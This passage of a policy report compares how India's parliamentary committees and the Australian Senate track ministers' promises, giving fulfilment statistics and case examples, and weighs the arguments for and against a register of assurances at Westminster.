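The ministry reports that departments have "implemented" 96 per cent of assurances in the Lok Sabha and 95 per cent in the Rajya Sabha. These percentages include promises that the committees dropped and statements they removed from the list. Departments actually fulfilled 87 per cent in the Lok Sabha and 77 per cent in the Rajya Sabha. These lower figures slightly understate the government's record because the total includes the removed statements, which were never promises. Without them, the shares are 88 and 86 per cent.

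These rates depend on what counts as fulfilment. The Rajya Sabha committee examined 247 implementation reports for the year to June 2025 and accepted only 164, about two-thirds, as fulfilling the promise. Of those accepted, 48 had taken a year or less and 37 had taken more than five years. The committee's secretariat reminded departments that filing a report does not fulfil a promise, and that only the committee decides when an entry is closed. The committee also complained that its data did not match the ministry's. It counted 699 pending promises, and dates alone probably don't explain the difference from the ministry's figure.

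One of the parliamentary committee's oldest cases concerns student elections at Banaras Hindu University. In December 2014 a minister said that a university committee was looking into whether the elections were viable. Almost ten years later, the department's report gave a chronology of meetings but did not say whether they were. The parliamentary committee treated the promise as partly fulfilled.

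A promise can also remain listed as pending after the government has acted. In December 2012 the finance minister promised a meeting with state governments about the shortage of centres that buy rice from farmers. The number of centres has since grown from fewer than 30,000 to more than 50,000. The food department submitted its implementation report in 2014 and several times afterwards, but the Ministry of Parliamentary Affairs never laid it before the House, and the promise was still pending 13 years later.

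A dispute over online shopping is more like the British technology cases. In July 2021 a minister told the Lok Sabha that the government was consulting on changes to its e-commerce rules, including on flash sales. Four years later the department asked the committee to drop the assurance. The department had issued guidelines on dark patterns, which are designs that manipulate customers, and said the rules had to fit a national policy that was still unfinished. In effect, it was arguing that it had kept the promise in a different form. The committee kept the assurance open and asked for the amendments within a fixed time, or at least a detailed report with milestones.

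The system may also change what ministers say. Under the government's manual, officials who draft replies must avoid the listed phrases unless the minister clearly intends to give an assurance. The Lok Sabha recorded 1,904 assurances over 73 sitting days in 2011 and 229 over 62 sitting days in 2025. Ministers may have become more careful, or the ministry may now pick out fewer statements, but the counts alone can't show which explanation is right.

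### Australia's undertakings

The Australian Senate's delegated legislation committee tracks narrower promises. It reviews the technical quality of regulations, not their policy, after ministers have made them. If a regulation lets a computer make decisions about people without explaining the safeguards, for example, the committee writes to the responsible minister or agency. The minister may then promise to change the regulation or, more often, the explanatory statement published with it.

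The committee adds each undertaking it accepts to a public index, with the name of the regulation and the date. The Parliament of Australia's *Index of undertakings* marks an undertaking "Outstanding" until the minister has carried it out, and then shows a second date. It has no category for undertakings that ministers have abandoned.

Unlike India's committees, this committee can threaten to have a regulation cancelled. The Senate can cancel most regulations within a limited period, and the committee can extend that period by giving notice of a motion to cancel. It gave nine such notices in 2024 and later withdrew them all, generally after a satisfactory answer or an undertaking. Once it withdraws a notice, it has to rely mainly on following up. It asks for an update every 30 days, and since August 2024 it has published a list of undertakings outstanding for more than 90 days and written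 to those responsible.

According to the Senate Standing Committee for the Scrutiny of Delegated Legislation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), ministers and agencies gave 93 undertakings in 2024 and carried out 65 of them, or 70 per cent, by the end of the year. The equivalent figure for 2023 was only 48 per cent. The new list may have helped, although it had been running for only a few months.

Most of these promises were easy to keep. Of the 93, 85 were to amend an explanatory statement, which a department can do without changing anybody's rights or duties. Harder promises seem to take longer. In the Parliament of Australia's *Index of undertakings 2023*, four of the seven promises to change or remake a regulation were still outstanding more than a year after ministers or departments made them, compared with three of the 54 other promises. These numbers are small, and three of the four outstanding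 promises on regulations came from the same minister on the same day. But the one promise from 2024 that involved changing an Act, on exemptions from money-laundering law, was also outstanding in the index.

Almost none of the British promises on cars, drones or online safety would appear in an index like this, because ministers made them while a bill was in Parliament, but India's system would cover them.

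### A register for Westminster

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for a register of ministers' promises at Westminster. The nearest idea comes from a Scottish Parliament research briefing (2024), which suggests a specialist unit, like those in the Swedish and Latvian parliaments, to review how laws have worked and support committees that do so. Kenya's Senate goes further, with a committee that checks whether the government has carried out its formal undertakings, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Sessional Committee on Implementation*.

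No one has made a proposal to debate, but foreign experience suggests what opponents would say. They could object to the work involved, since India's system needs a ministry, two committees and registers in every department. A British government that already misses most deadlines for statutory reviews might well neglect another obligation. But Westminster could avoid searching every debate for promises if departments published the lists their bill teams already keep and members pointed out anything missing.

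It would also be hard to decide which assurances count, since some are as vague as Hayes's offer to come back to an MP if he had more to say. The Rajya Sabha removed 1,209 statements from its list, which shows how often this problem arises. Limiting a register to promises of a specific document, body or consultation would avoid most of these disputes, but it would leave out promises to "consider" something.

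The most serious objection to a register of ministers' assurances is that ministers would promise less. A minister who knew that a committee would ask about an assurance every month might refuse to give one. In the Commons, where the government usually wins votes, MPs could then lose a useful concession. Peers are in a stronger position because they can respond to a refusal by voting to amend the bill, as they did on AI and copyright. A minister facing likely defeat in the Lords would still have a reason to make a promise, and the register would make it harder to promise something the department had no plans to deliver.
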